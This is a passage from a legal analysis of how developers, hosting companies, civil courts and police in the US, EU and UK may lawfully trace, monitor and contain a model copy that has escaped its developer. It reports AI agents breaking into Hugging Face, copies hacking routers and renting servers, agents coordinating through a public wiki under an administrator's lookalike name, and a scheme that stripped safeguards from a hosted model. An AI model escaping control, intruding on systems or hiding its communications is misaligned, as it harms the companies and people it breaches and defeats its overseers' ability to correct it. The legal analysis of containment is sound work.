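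Alternatively, a judge could treat the AI as a tool of its developer, following the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's agent. The developer is a corporation and therefore a person. Treating the AI as a tool seems natural for OpenAI's agents in July, which were running on OpenAI's own hardware, but strained for a copy that has escaped from its developer.

If the developer is treated as the trespasser, the exclusion for contracts may apply. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face at the time of the intrusion. Once Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in, OpenAI could have been a person it knew to have a contract for access to part of its systems. If so, the FBI could not have relied on the trespasser exception from then on. Hugging Face could still have recorded the intrusion as a party to the communications or to protect its service.

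The contract causes a different difficulty in Ohio, where someone or something rented the server. A customer who breaks a hosting company's rules is normally in breach of contract, not a trespasser. The company could argue that it knowingly contracted only with the cardholder named on the payment, not with this customer. But under general contract law, an agreement obtained by fraud often stands until the deceived party cancels it. It is safer for the company to cancel the rental first and leave the machine running under its own control while police watch. The copy would then have no contract or permission to be there, although cancelling might alert it.

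The copy, by contrast, hacked into the router and has no contract with the household. If the router were in Ohio, the remaining obstacles would be whether the copy counts as a "person" and how to separate its traffic from the family's.

### Watching the router

The developer most wants an address from the router, because it would show where the traffic goes next. Under US law, collecting even an address needs a justification. The pen register statute applies to anyone who records addressing data, not only to the police, and a violation carries up to a year in prison. Government lawyers can apply for a court order to collect this data, as can state police officers and investigators unless state law forbids it, but private companies cannot. The applicant must certify that the data is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. An order granted to a federal prosecutor can cover every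 US provider along the chain without naming each one.

Providers do not need an order to record addressing data if they do so to run their service, to protect themselves or their users from abuse, or with the user's consent. The hosting company in Ohio may therefore log every address that the rented server contacts. The log would lead the developer to the Dutch router but not to anything beyond it.

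US exceptions are no defence under Dutch law for watching traffic at the router. The EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member countries, with limited exceptions, to prohibit tapping other people's communications without their consent. The Dutch criminal code prohibits recording other people's data traffic with a technical device, but exempts recording by or on behalf of the person entitled to the connection, except in cases of evident misuse. The householder could therefore probably let the developer watch the router's traffic. The recording would also contain personal data about other people in the house, which EU law regulates separately.

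UK law is stricter about consent than US federal law. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, consent generally makes an interception lawful only if both the sender and the recipient agree. However, a person with the right to control a private network does not commit the criminal offence of unlawful interception by intercepting messages on it, so a British company could still watch an AI moving through its own office network.

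### What a hosting company may hand over

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act governs what a company that offers messaging, storage or computing to the public may disclose voluntarily. The company may disclose content with the consent of the sender or recipient or, for files it stores or processes, of the customer. It may disclose records with the customer's consent. It may also disclose either kind where this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting its own rights or property. Otherwise the rules depend on who is asking:

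| | US government body | Private party, such as the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | In an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury; also to law enforcement if the company came across it inadvertently and it appears to concern a crime | Generally not |
| Non-content records | In the same kind of emergency | Yes |

In step 3, the hosting company may therefore give the developer the payment details, login addresses and traffic volumes for the Ohio server, but it would often have to refuse the FBI the same records until the FBI obtained a legal order. The FBI could not safely avoid this requirement by having the developer request the records, because a court might treat the developer as the government's agent.

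The Act permits these disclosures but does not require them. The hosting company may have promised its customers confidentiality, and state privacy laws may also apply. The company has good reason to be careful when the developer has only a suspicion, because a rival could falsely claim that a model had escaped to find out who rents a particular server.

Content is much harder for the developer to get. Files that a customer uploads to a rented server are generally content, probably including the weights, even if the developer owns them. The hosting company may copy the disk to preserve evidence, but section 2702 limits when it may give the copy to the developer. The customer could consent to the disclosure, but here the customer is a fraudster or an AI. The company could argue that it needs the developer's help to protect its own service, for example to identify a program attacking its other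 customers. That would justify sharing the files the developer needs for the task, but probably not the whole disk.

To confirm its suspicion less intrusively, the developer can send the hosting company a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short string that in practice only an identical file will produce. The company can then search its storage for a match. Confirming a match discloses something about the content of a customer's file, but far less than handing over the disk would. The check fails if someone has altered or compressed the weights, since any change produces a different hash.

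A copy running on a rented server without endangering anyone would not justify an emergency disclosure, even if it caused financial loss. If the copy were interfering with a hospital's equipment, and the hosting company believed in good faith that someone was in danger of death or serious injury, the company could give the police both content and records at once.

The answer changes if the developer is the platform's customer. If OpenAI's agents were acting as its tools when they opened the account that held the stolen Hugging Face credentials, OpenAI would be the customer and could consent to the platform disclosing everything in the account.

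### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives private entities broader permission to monitor systems than the older privacy statutes do. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) explains that a private entity may monitor its own systems, including the information they store, process or carry, for a cybersecurity purpose. It may do the same on another entity's systems with that entity's authorization and written consent. The permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". According to Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law*, this wording removed the possibility of lawsuits under the Wiretap Act or its state equivalents.

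If the hosting company signed a consent, the developer would therefore have a good argument that it may examine content on the Ohio server. Someone could object that a rented server is the customer's system, not the company's, so the wrong party consented. The developer must also be examining the content to protect a system or information from a cybersecurity threat or vulnerability. A copy that hacks routers is clearly a cybersecurity threat. If the copy were doing nothing harmful, the developer would have to argue that the examination protects the confidentiality of the model's weights.

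The 2015 Act also allows "defensive measures", which are actions or techniques that detect, prevent or mitigate a threat. A company may use them on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent. The Act does not legalise hack-back, because the definition excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system, or information on it, belonging to someone who has not consented. The definition covers a decoy password on the developer's own network but not a marker that wipes a stranger's disk. If the hosting company consents in writing, deleting the weights from its server could qualify.

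Sources disagree about whether the Act protects a company from lawsuits over its use of defensive measures. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities with liability protection. WilmerHale says the protection covers monitoring but not the operation of defensive measures. The statute supports WilmerHale's reading, because its liability section covers monitoring systems and sharing or receiving information, and does not mention operating a defensive measure. A developer that crashed the hosting company's server while removing the weights could still rely on the Act's permission to operate defensive measures, but not on its protection from lawsuits.

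Companies may also share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government, after removing personal information not directly related to the threat. The Act protects this sharing from antitrust claims, which could help if several AI developers wanted to exchange information about a rogue model. The developer could probably send hosting companies the addresses a copy is using and a description of how it breaks in.

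It is less certain that the Act covers a transcript of the model's reasoning or a list of its behavioural quirks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and its definitions do not explicitly include edge devices such as home routers. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI, but he still wanted Congress to update them.

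Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) records a renewal on 12 November that ran to 30 January 2026. After another gap of a few days, President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that ran to 30 September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The Act was therefore in force during the Hugging Face intrusion. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the next stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December.

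In early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire within days. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years and the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not support a long extension without new limits on what he regards as government interference with online speech. Congress may well pass another stopgap. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that lawmakers were discussing a temporary funding measure lasting until February or March, and earlier measures of this kind have also extended the Act.

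It is hard to tell how much a lapse would reduce cooperation. Before the first lapse, some congressional staff estimated that information sharing could fall by as much as 80%, according to WilmerHale. A year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from taking part. The Act was in force for most of that year, so a long lapse could be worse.

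A lapse would remove the Ohio developer's clearest permission to examine the server's content. The company and the developer would have to rely on the provider exception in the Wiretap Act and the similar one in section 2702, both of which depend on protecting the hosting company. A written consent signed this month should therefore state what the developer is doing to stop the fraud or protect the company's other customers, if that is part of the work.

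## What personal data may an investigator collect and share?

In Europe, a responder with permission to read a server or monitor a router must also comply with data protection law, which governs how organisations handle information about people. The EU's main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

The GDPR protects people, so recording an AI's posts and commands does not in itself make them personal data. But they are usually mixed with information about people. In the running case, the account in Ohio includes the cardholder's name, the disk may hold files that the copy stole from victims, the Dutch router handles a family's browsing, and human users have posted on the same wiki as the copy.

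Some ways of tracing an AI collect more personal data than others. Bollinger and colleagues recommend checking domain and hosting records, which mostly concern machines, for signs that an AI is spreading. They also recommend collecting chat transcripts that users have shared publicly, in which people may discuss their health or their marriages. The GDPR still applies to information that people have made public themselves.

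An American responder may fall outside the GDPR. The regulation covers organisations established in the EU, and others only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. Downloading an AI's posts from a wiki probably isn't monitoring people, but recording a Dutch family's internet traffic for weeks probably is. Even a responder outside the GDPR may need help from a Dutch internet provider that must comply with it. The US has no general federal equivalent, and the most similar state privacy laws usually have exceptions for responding to security incidents.

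### When an IP address is personal data

Information is personal data if it relates to someone whom the holder or another person could identify by means reasonably likely to be used. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued his government for storing the IP addresses of people who visited its websites. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that such an address is personal data for a website operator that has a legal way to get the visitor's name from the internet provider. The court pointed out that after a cyberattack, an operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain the name. An investigator tracing an attack is in much the same position, and should treat the Dutch household's IP address as personal data. The IP address of a company's server usually isn't personal data, unless it leads to an individual customer.

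The same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had replaced people's names with codes before sending their comments to a consultancy. The court held that the comments remained personal data for the agency, which could reverse the coding, but not necessarily for a recipient that couldn't. The agency still had to tell people in advance who would receive their comments. A developer could therefore send another AI company a coded list of accounts that the recipient had no realistic way to decode, but would keep its own duties towards the people on the list. Publishing the list is riskier, because a reader may be able to identify those people.

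### A lawful reason to collect

Every use of personal data needs one of the legal grounds listed in the GDPR. Consent is rarely practical when the responder doesn't know who the people are, and the Dutch householder cannot consent for everyone else who uses the router. A private responder will usually rely on "legitimate interests", which involves a three-part test:

- The responder, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in the investigation.
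- The responder needs the data for that purpose and could not reasonably manage with less.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the responder's interest.

Recital 49, in the GDPR's preamble, recognises a legitimate interest in using personal data as far as is "strictly necessary and proportionate" for network security. It mentions emergency response teams, network providers and security firms but not AI developers or independent researchers, who would have to explain their own interest. A wish to help the police is not normally enough, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about Meta that a private company cannot normally claim fighting crime as its own legitimate interest if this is unrelated to its business. A developer trying to recover control of its model has a better claim.

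The second part does more to limit the investigation. The developer needs the times and destinations of the copy's connections through the Dutch router, but not the pages the family reads. Recording everything could also capture data about health, religion or sex life, and the GDPR requires more than legitimate interests to process such data. The developer may not need the household's name either, because it can send the IP address and the times to the internet provider or the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and ask them to pass on a warning and a request for permission.

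Article 10 also restricts data about criminal offences, which a private body may use only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. The article does not cover logs of what the copy did, since the copy is not a person, but it may well cover a file naming the suspected thief. EU countries differ on how far mere suspicion counts as offence data and on what uses they authorise. Dutch law lets a company use such data to protect itself against crimes that target it, which would help the developer if a thief took its weights. An independent researcher who was not a victim would have more difficulty. Wrongly linking the cardholder to the fraud would also harm someone who is already a victim of it.

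### Who must be told, and when

A responder that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, or sooner if it contacts them or discloses the data to someone else before then. In Ohio this notice could warn the thief, or the copy itself if it reads the account's email. The GDPR makes an exception where notice would be impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the work. The responder must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a general notice. It should record why it is delaying, and reconsider once the copy is offline. The UK separately exempts responders where notice would be likely to prejudice the detection of crime.

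Under the GDPR's 72-hour rule, an organisation that decides how personal data is used must report a breach of that data to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The duty falls on the organisation whose data was exposed, not on the developer whose AI broke in. If the GDPR applied to the two organisations that learned of Claude's intrusions from Anthropic in July, and personal data was involved, their 72 hours would have started around then. The rule did not require Anthropic to tell them, so a victim can remain unaware of a breach for as long as the developer says nothing.

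Reporting to a regulator takes staff time, but a company can send an incomplete report and add details later. The report doesn't alert the intruder, whereas a public warning might. If a breach creates a high risk for people, the company must tell them without undue delay, although the preamble allows for the interests of police when early disclosure could hamper an investigation.

Transfers outside the EU may cause more delay. A Dutch provider that wants to send customer data to the developer in the US needs a legal basis for the transfer as well as for the disclosure. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, allows transfers to American companies that have signed up. Many nonprofits are not eligible, so the sender may need to sign standard contract clauses with them and assess the risks first. An exception for occasional transfers that are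 necessary for a legal claim could cover the one address the developer needs to sue a thief, but not a continuous feed of customer records.

### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki published a large set of the agents' posts. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that the operator runs the German-language wiki from Graz, Austria, so the GDPR covers the operator. The GDPR covers the researchers only if they are established in the EU or were monitoring people there.

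In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the researchers write that they tried to redact all personally identifiable information. They released only content they believed came from AI agents, except for one kind of legitimate human activity, which was moderators deleting the agents' posts. This fits the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which is to use no more personal data than the purpose requires.

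DSEwiki had been edited only 20 times in the previous decade, so telling people from agents was easier there than it would be on a busy site, where mistakes are more likely. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also released a list of edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Any human editor wrongly included in such a list would have their work publicly attributed to a rogue AI.

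The agents' IP addresses are mostly not a privacy problem. According to collusion.wiki, the agents used addresses belonging to the cloud companies AWS and DigitalOcean, and to Tor, a network that hides users' addresses by relaying their traffic through volunteers' computers. A Tor address could lead to a volunteer, so there is some reason to redact it. A common method is to remove the second half of the address. For the older type of IP address, this leaves 65,536 possibilities, which hides a single household quite well. But the researchers warn that the wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses. Redaction would achieve little if a reader could find the full address in that log by matching an edit's text and time.

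Some information about people remained even after the filtering. Cornelißen describes a moderator who deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks, so the record of his deletions shows when he was at his computer. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes a passage from the researchers' report about edits the agents made under a name that looked identical to an administrator's. Removing the administrator's name protects him but also removes part of the evidence of impersonation. The researchers also counted 33 OpenAI-related addresses among the visitors on 26 June. The count identifies nobody, but the researchers had to examine human visitors' addresses to produce it.

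The publication would probably pass the three-part test. The public had a strong interest in learning about an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, and the risk to the people who remained in the data was small. EU countries must also make allowances for journalism and academic work, though these vary by country. Correcting mistakes after publication would be harder. The researchers had reconstructed pages that moderators had deleted, and on the day of publication Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, offered the data as a searchable database that anyone could download. If the researchers had to erase a post at someone's request, they would also have to take reasonable steps to inform others who had republished it, but they could not recall every copy.

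### British law and the police

UK law removes the balancing test for some purposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", in force since February 2026, which includes detecting, investigating or preventing crime and responding to an emergency. A private responder relying on the list doesn't have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, but it must still need the data and comply with its other duties, including the rules on criminal offence data.

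The crime category may not cover a model that copied itself with no human involved, because only a person can commit a computer misuse offence. In practice, a responder would rarely know at the start whether a human was involved, and could reasonably investigate a suspected theft. The emergency category covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, so it could apply to a copy that was disabling hospitals but not to one that was only using a rented server. The Act mentions network security only as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest, so an investigator relying on it alone must apply the full test.

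EU police forces work under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. They may use personal data where their legal tasks require it, and national law can let them delay telling people that their data is being used, to avoid harming an investigation. They must also distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, victims and others, which would protect the Dutch household. A developer that sends evidence to the police must still follow the GDPR in its own work. If it is outside the EU, it may receive little personal data in return, because the directive lets police send such data directly to a private company there only in specific cases where this is strictly necessary for a police task.

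### The EU's 2026 reforms

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that organisations would have to report a breach only if it posed a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. They would report through a single online point set up by the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. Breached organisations would have less paperwork during an incident, but regulators would hear about fewer break-ins.

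The proposal also addressed when coded data stops being personal for a particular organisation. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the proposed changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research. The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for coded data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

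Another proposed change would let scientific researchers publish a general notice when notifying each person individually would be impossible or disproportionate, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. This would make little difference to someone studying a wiki's logs, because the GDPR already has a similar exception for data collected indirectly. None of these changes is law yet, so a responder in December 2026 must follow the existing rules.

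### Does data protection law block incident response?

The best evidence that data protection law hinders investigators comes from WHOIS, the public directory of who owns each internet domain. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, domain companies hid most owners' names and contact details. In a 2021 survey by two industry groups that fight online abuse, many security investigators said this had made their work harder. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a later cybersecurity law, requires domain companies to answer justified requests for such data within 72 hours.

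The GDPR gave domain companies little reason to share data with investigators, though it did not forbid them to. A company that discloses too much risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while one that refuses a private request usually risks nothing under the GDPR. The Dutch internet provider in the running case would face the same choice. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice accepted that copyright owners may sometimes collect the IP addresses of suspected file-sharers and seek their names. But the same year, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a ruling that let the provider Ziggo withhold customers' names from a film distributor, because the distributor had not been clear enough about what it would do to the people it identified. A developer that explained its purpose and asked the provider only to pass on a message would have a better chance, but the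 provider could still refuse.

The claim is much weaker for data a responder already holds. The GDPR allows a company to search its own logs for an intruder, warn a victim and report a crime, as long as it uses no more personal data than it needs. No one has shown that the law caused the longest delay in the wiki case, either. Addresses tied to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and on 4 September the public learned from outside researchers what had happened there.

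## Can a civil court authorise a company to pursue its own model?

A hosting company or internet provider that refuses a private request for data may have to comply if a court orders it to. Companies that fight cybercrime already file civil lawsuits against people they can't name, then ask the judge for orders against the businesses that supply those people with domains, servers and connections. The developer in the running case could try the same, but the law behind these orders assumes that a person did something wrong.

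### How Microsoft shuts down a botnet

US courts let a plaintiff sue unknown defendants as "John Does" and name them later. If warning the defendants would defeat the order's purpose, the plaintiff can ask for a temporary restraining order without notifying them. The plaintiff must give sworn facts showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the defendants can be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it or replace it with a preliminary injunction while the case continues.

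The defendants are often abroad and ignore the case, so the important orders go to companies not accused of wrongdoing. Judges can issue these orders under the All Writs Act, which gives them a general power to make their other orders effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that this power covers innocent third parties if the burden on them is reasonable.

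Microsoft used this route against Trickbot, a network of more than a million infected computers that criminals used to steal bank logins and spread ransomware. On 6 October 2020, Microsoft and a financial industry group sued two John Does in a federal court in Virginia. They relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, trademark law and trespass, and on copyright because Trickbot contained some of Microsoft's code. The judge granted a restraining order the same day that let Microsoft have hosting companies disable Trickbot's control servers and refuse its operators new ones. By 18 October, Microsoft and its partners around the world had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. Seven of the other eight were infected household or office devices, which no hosting company controlled. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* adds that telecommunications companies helped cut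 the operators off from infected machines, including routers. But the operators rebuilt part of the network and kept using Trickbot until early 2022.

Many of Microsoft's cases target domains instead of servers. On 10 June 2026, Microsoft filed a case under seal against two malware operations. It obtained an order requiring domain companies to transfer the domains to Microsoft or disable them, and to preserve the related material. Once Microsoft controls a domain, infected computers that try to contact the criminals through it reach a Microsoft server, called a sinkhole, which can record the computers' addresses.

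### Stolen access to AI

Microsoft has also used this method against people who misused AI. In December 2024 it sued ten John Does in Virginia over a scheme that used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, remove safeguards and resell the access. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and copyright, trademark and racketeering statutes, plus two under Virginia law. It justifies suing in Virginia on the grounds that the defendants used .org and .net addresses and the companies running those registries are based there.

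The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some of the scheme's members started blaming one another after the court unsealed the case in January, and several suspected members did so in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the US but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

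The case is a useful precedent for tracing people who steal access to a model. It is a weaker one for escaped weights, because the models were still running on Microsoft's computers, where it could see how the defendants used them.

### Subpoenas for the customer's name

A plaintiff in federal court usually can't demand evidence until both sides have met to plan the case, which is impossible if nobody knows who the defendant is. A judge can make an exception for good cause and allow an early subpoena to a company that may be able to identify the defendant. Copyright owners have used these subpoenas many times to get the names of suspected file-sharers from internet providers. Ohio's state courts also let a person petition for this information before suing anyone, if the person has first tried to get the holder to provide it voluntarily.

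In the running case, a subpoena could force the hosting company to produce the payment details and login addresses, which US privacy law already allows it to give the developer. The developer could not subpoena the customer's files from the company, because courts have held that the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. Even the records it could get might not help much, because the payment details lead to the innocent cardholder and the login addresses may lead only to the Dutch router.

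Copyright law offers a quicker route. A court clerk can issue a subpoena for the identity of an alleged infringer without a lawsuit or a judge's decision, and an owner can send a hosting company a takedown notice without going to court. Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice in March 2023, asking it to remove a tool for downloading the leaked weights of its LLaMA model. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since US law requires a human author and weights are produced by an automated training process. A takedown notice would also tend to alert whoever rented the server, because hosting companies normally tell the customer.

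### Who is the defendant if no human took the weights?

A lawsuit needs a defendant that the law recognises, such as a person or a company, and an AI is neither. The developer could still sue "the person who rented the server" if it had grounds to think there was one. A lawyer who files a federal complaint certifies that its factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be after investigation. If the developer's own logs show the model copying itself out with no human involved, its lawyer may be unable to honestly certify the claim that a person rented the server. The All Writs Act doesn't help, because it only supports orders in a case that is already valid.

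The hosting company is a possible defendant, but at first it has done nothing wrong. Trademark owners can sometimes sue a domain name itself when they can't find the person who registered it, but there is no equivalent lawsuit for a file of weights.

Going to court also carries a risk for the developer. To get an urgent order, it would have to state under oath that its model escaped and why the escape is dangerous. Anyone the escaped copy harmed could later use that statement in a lawsuit against the developer.

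### Seizing the weights as a trade secret

Weights are probably a trade secret if the developer took reasonable measures to protect them and they are valuable because others don't have them. An escape doesn't prove that the measures were unreasonable, but a defendant would argue that it does. If the escaped copy published the weights, the secret could be lost altogether.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, only "a person" can misappropriate a secret, so a model that copies its own weights does not violate the Act. A human who finds the copy and runs it, knowing where it came from, is probably misappropriating it. The Act also covers someone who uses a secret knowing that they acquired it "by accident or mistake". The developer could try to sue a hosting company on this basis if it kept the copy running after a warning, although a court might well decide that storing a customer's file is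 not using it.

The developer would have to prove its case against the particular defendant it sued. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the AI company xAI lost because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI employees.

In extraordinary circumstances, the Act lets a judge order a seizure without notice (18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(2)). The applicant must show that:

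- an ordinary court order would not be enough, because the target would evade it;
- without the seizure, the applicant would suffer immediate and irreparable harm, which outweighs the harm to the target and substantially outweighs any harm to third parties;
- the target probably misappropriated the secret by improper means, or conspired to;
- the target actually has the secret and the property to be seized;
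- the target would destroy, move or hide the material if warned.

The application must also describe what to seize and, as far as is reasonable, where it is. The applicant must not have publicised its request.

Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure. Neither the owner nor its agents may take part, but an independent technical expert can help. The court keeps what the officers take and must hold a hearing within seven days. Until the hearing, any seized disk must stay off the internet unless both sides agree otherwise. In one of the first such cases, *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), the judge had marshals copy contact lists from a former employee's computer and delete the originals.

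This procedure would work against a thief who kept stolen weights on a computer at home. It would almost certainly fail against the hosting company in Ohio, which has the disk but did not misappropriate anything. The Senate committee that reported the bill gave nearly this example, saying that a company whose server held someone else's stolen secret would not be subject to seizure. The committee added that a court could still issue an ordinary injunction. That injunction could require the hosting company to disconnect the server and preserve the disk, but getting one would again require a valid claim against someone.

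### British orders against innocent companies

English courts can order an innocent company to identify a wrongdoer before anyone sues the wrongdoer. The power comes from *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1974), in which a patent owner wanted the names of people importing a chemical that infringed its patent. The applicant must show that someone arguably committed a wrong, that it needs the information to seek redress, and that the company was mixed up in the wrong, even innocently. The judge also considers whether disclosure is proportionate, and the applicant usually pays the company's costs.

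None of the machines in the running case is in the UK, but an escaped copy could easily rent one there. Microsoft went to court in both the UK and Florida over RedVDS, a service that rented cheap virtual computers to criminals. It used the UK courts because a UK-based provider hosted the service, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. The lawsuits sought the domains and information about RedVDS's operators and users, according to Chambers, in *Microsoft moves against global cybercrime service linked to millions in fraud losses*.

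English procedure is fairly well suited to a developer that doesn't know who has its weights. Judges grant orders against "persons unknown", and since October 2022 claimants have been able to ask permission to serve some information orders on companies abroad. But a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which makes a third party disclose information, still requires a wrongdoer. If only the model was involved in the escape, the developer would have to argue that someone running or hiding the copy had breached its confidence, and there might be no such person.

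### What an order permits on a machine

Most of these orders require a company to do something with its own equipment. They don't give the plaintiff a right to log in. An order requiring the hosting company in Ohio to suspend the server would not allow the developer to try the password in its logs.

Some orders have gone further. In 2011 Microsoft obtained one against the Rustock spam botnet, partly because the spam misused its trademarks. On 16 March its staff went with US marshals to hosting companies in seven cities, where they gathered evidence and in some cases removed servers. If an escaped model sold services under its developer's name, the developer might be able to bring a similar claim. Without one, it would be hard to justify taking an innocent hosting company's hardware.

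In 2013 Microsoft used domains it had seized under a court order to send a new settings file to computers infected with the Citadel malware, so that their owners could reach antivirus websites again. The Swiss security project abuse.ch objected that Microsoft was changing strangers' computers without their consent. If copies of a model received instructions through a domain, a developer that seized it could send them an instruction to stop. The developer should ask the judge to approve that step explicitly, because control of a domain does not clearly include permission to change what happens on the computers that contact it.

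Courts can act within hours, but preparing a case often takes much longer. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft discovered the theft of AI access in July and August 2024 and sued that December. Microsoft found that RedVDS customers could wipe a server and get a new IP address in minutes. An escaped copy of a model could probably do the same.

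One partial solution is for the judge to appoint a court monitor to oversee the order as the case goes on. Microsoft credits monitors with helping it disrupt hackers' new infrastructure quickly. A developer could ask for a monitor to approve adding servers to the order as the copy moved, but each server would still have to be within the court's jurisdiction. Asking the hosting company to preserve the disk will usually be faster.

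### What a victim can learn from the developer

A lawsuit can also force an AI's owner to reveal what it knows. In discovery, the stage before trial when the parties obtain evidence, a victim can demand documents, ask written questions and examine employees under oath. The victim can also subpoena outsiders, such as the services whose accounts OpenAI's agents used in July.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first private lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, rather than Hugging Face itself. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, seeking an injunction against unauthorized access by OpenAI or its agents but no damages, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". California brought its own case in November, according to Stanciuc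 (2026), *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

To have standing, LASST must show that it suffered an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The argument is plausible because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient injury in a similar claim in 2023. Hugging Face would have a much simpler case for standing. LASST's founder said there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face was not acting, and that this was why LASST went ahead.

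A California law in force since January stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind. Much of the complaint relies on reports that OpenAI and METR had already published, and discovery could add evidence of what staff knew at the time. The complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted its tests on 7 July, days before the attack. Emails about the restart could show whether anyone realised that the agents had already reached the internet.

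OpenAI decided what METR's investigators could examine, but in a lawsuit the judge settles disputes over what a company must produce. The plaintiff's requests still have to be relevant, judges often keep trade secrets confidential, and communications with lawyers are usually privileged. A company may try to protect an incident report by having its lawyers commission it, but this doesn't always work. After a 2019 data breach, a court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the prospect of lawsuits.

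Judges are also reluctant to let one side copy everything on the other's computers. In *John B. v. Goetz* (2008), the Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Ohio, set aside orders allowing this. A victim of an escaped copy would more likely receive selected logs from the developer, which would end when the weights left the developer's systems. To follow the copy after that, the victim would need to subpoena the companies whose machines it used.

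## When can police search remotely, and do they need a human suspect?

Police, unlike a plaintiff, can start an investigation without anyone to accuse. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a warrant can be issued to search a place where evidence of a crime is likely to be found, even if the owner isn't a suspect. Police could therefore search the server in Ohio even though the hosting company is innocent and nobody knows who rented it. But they need a suspected crime, and if a model escaped without human help, it is not obvious that anyone committed one.

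### What police can demand from a hosting company

The Stored Communications Act limits what data a hosting company may hand over voluntarily, but it also lets the government force the company to hand over data. The government has to show more to get more revealing information, and an order under the Wiretap Act requires the strongest showing.

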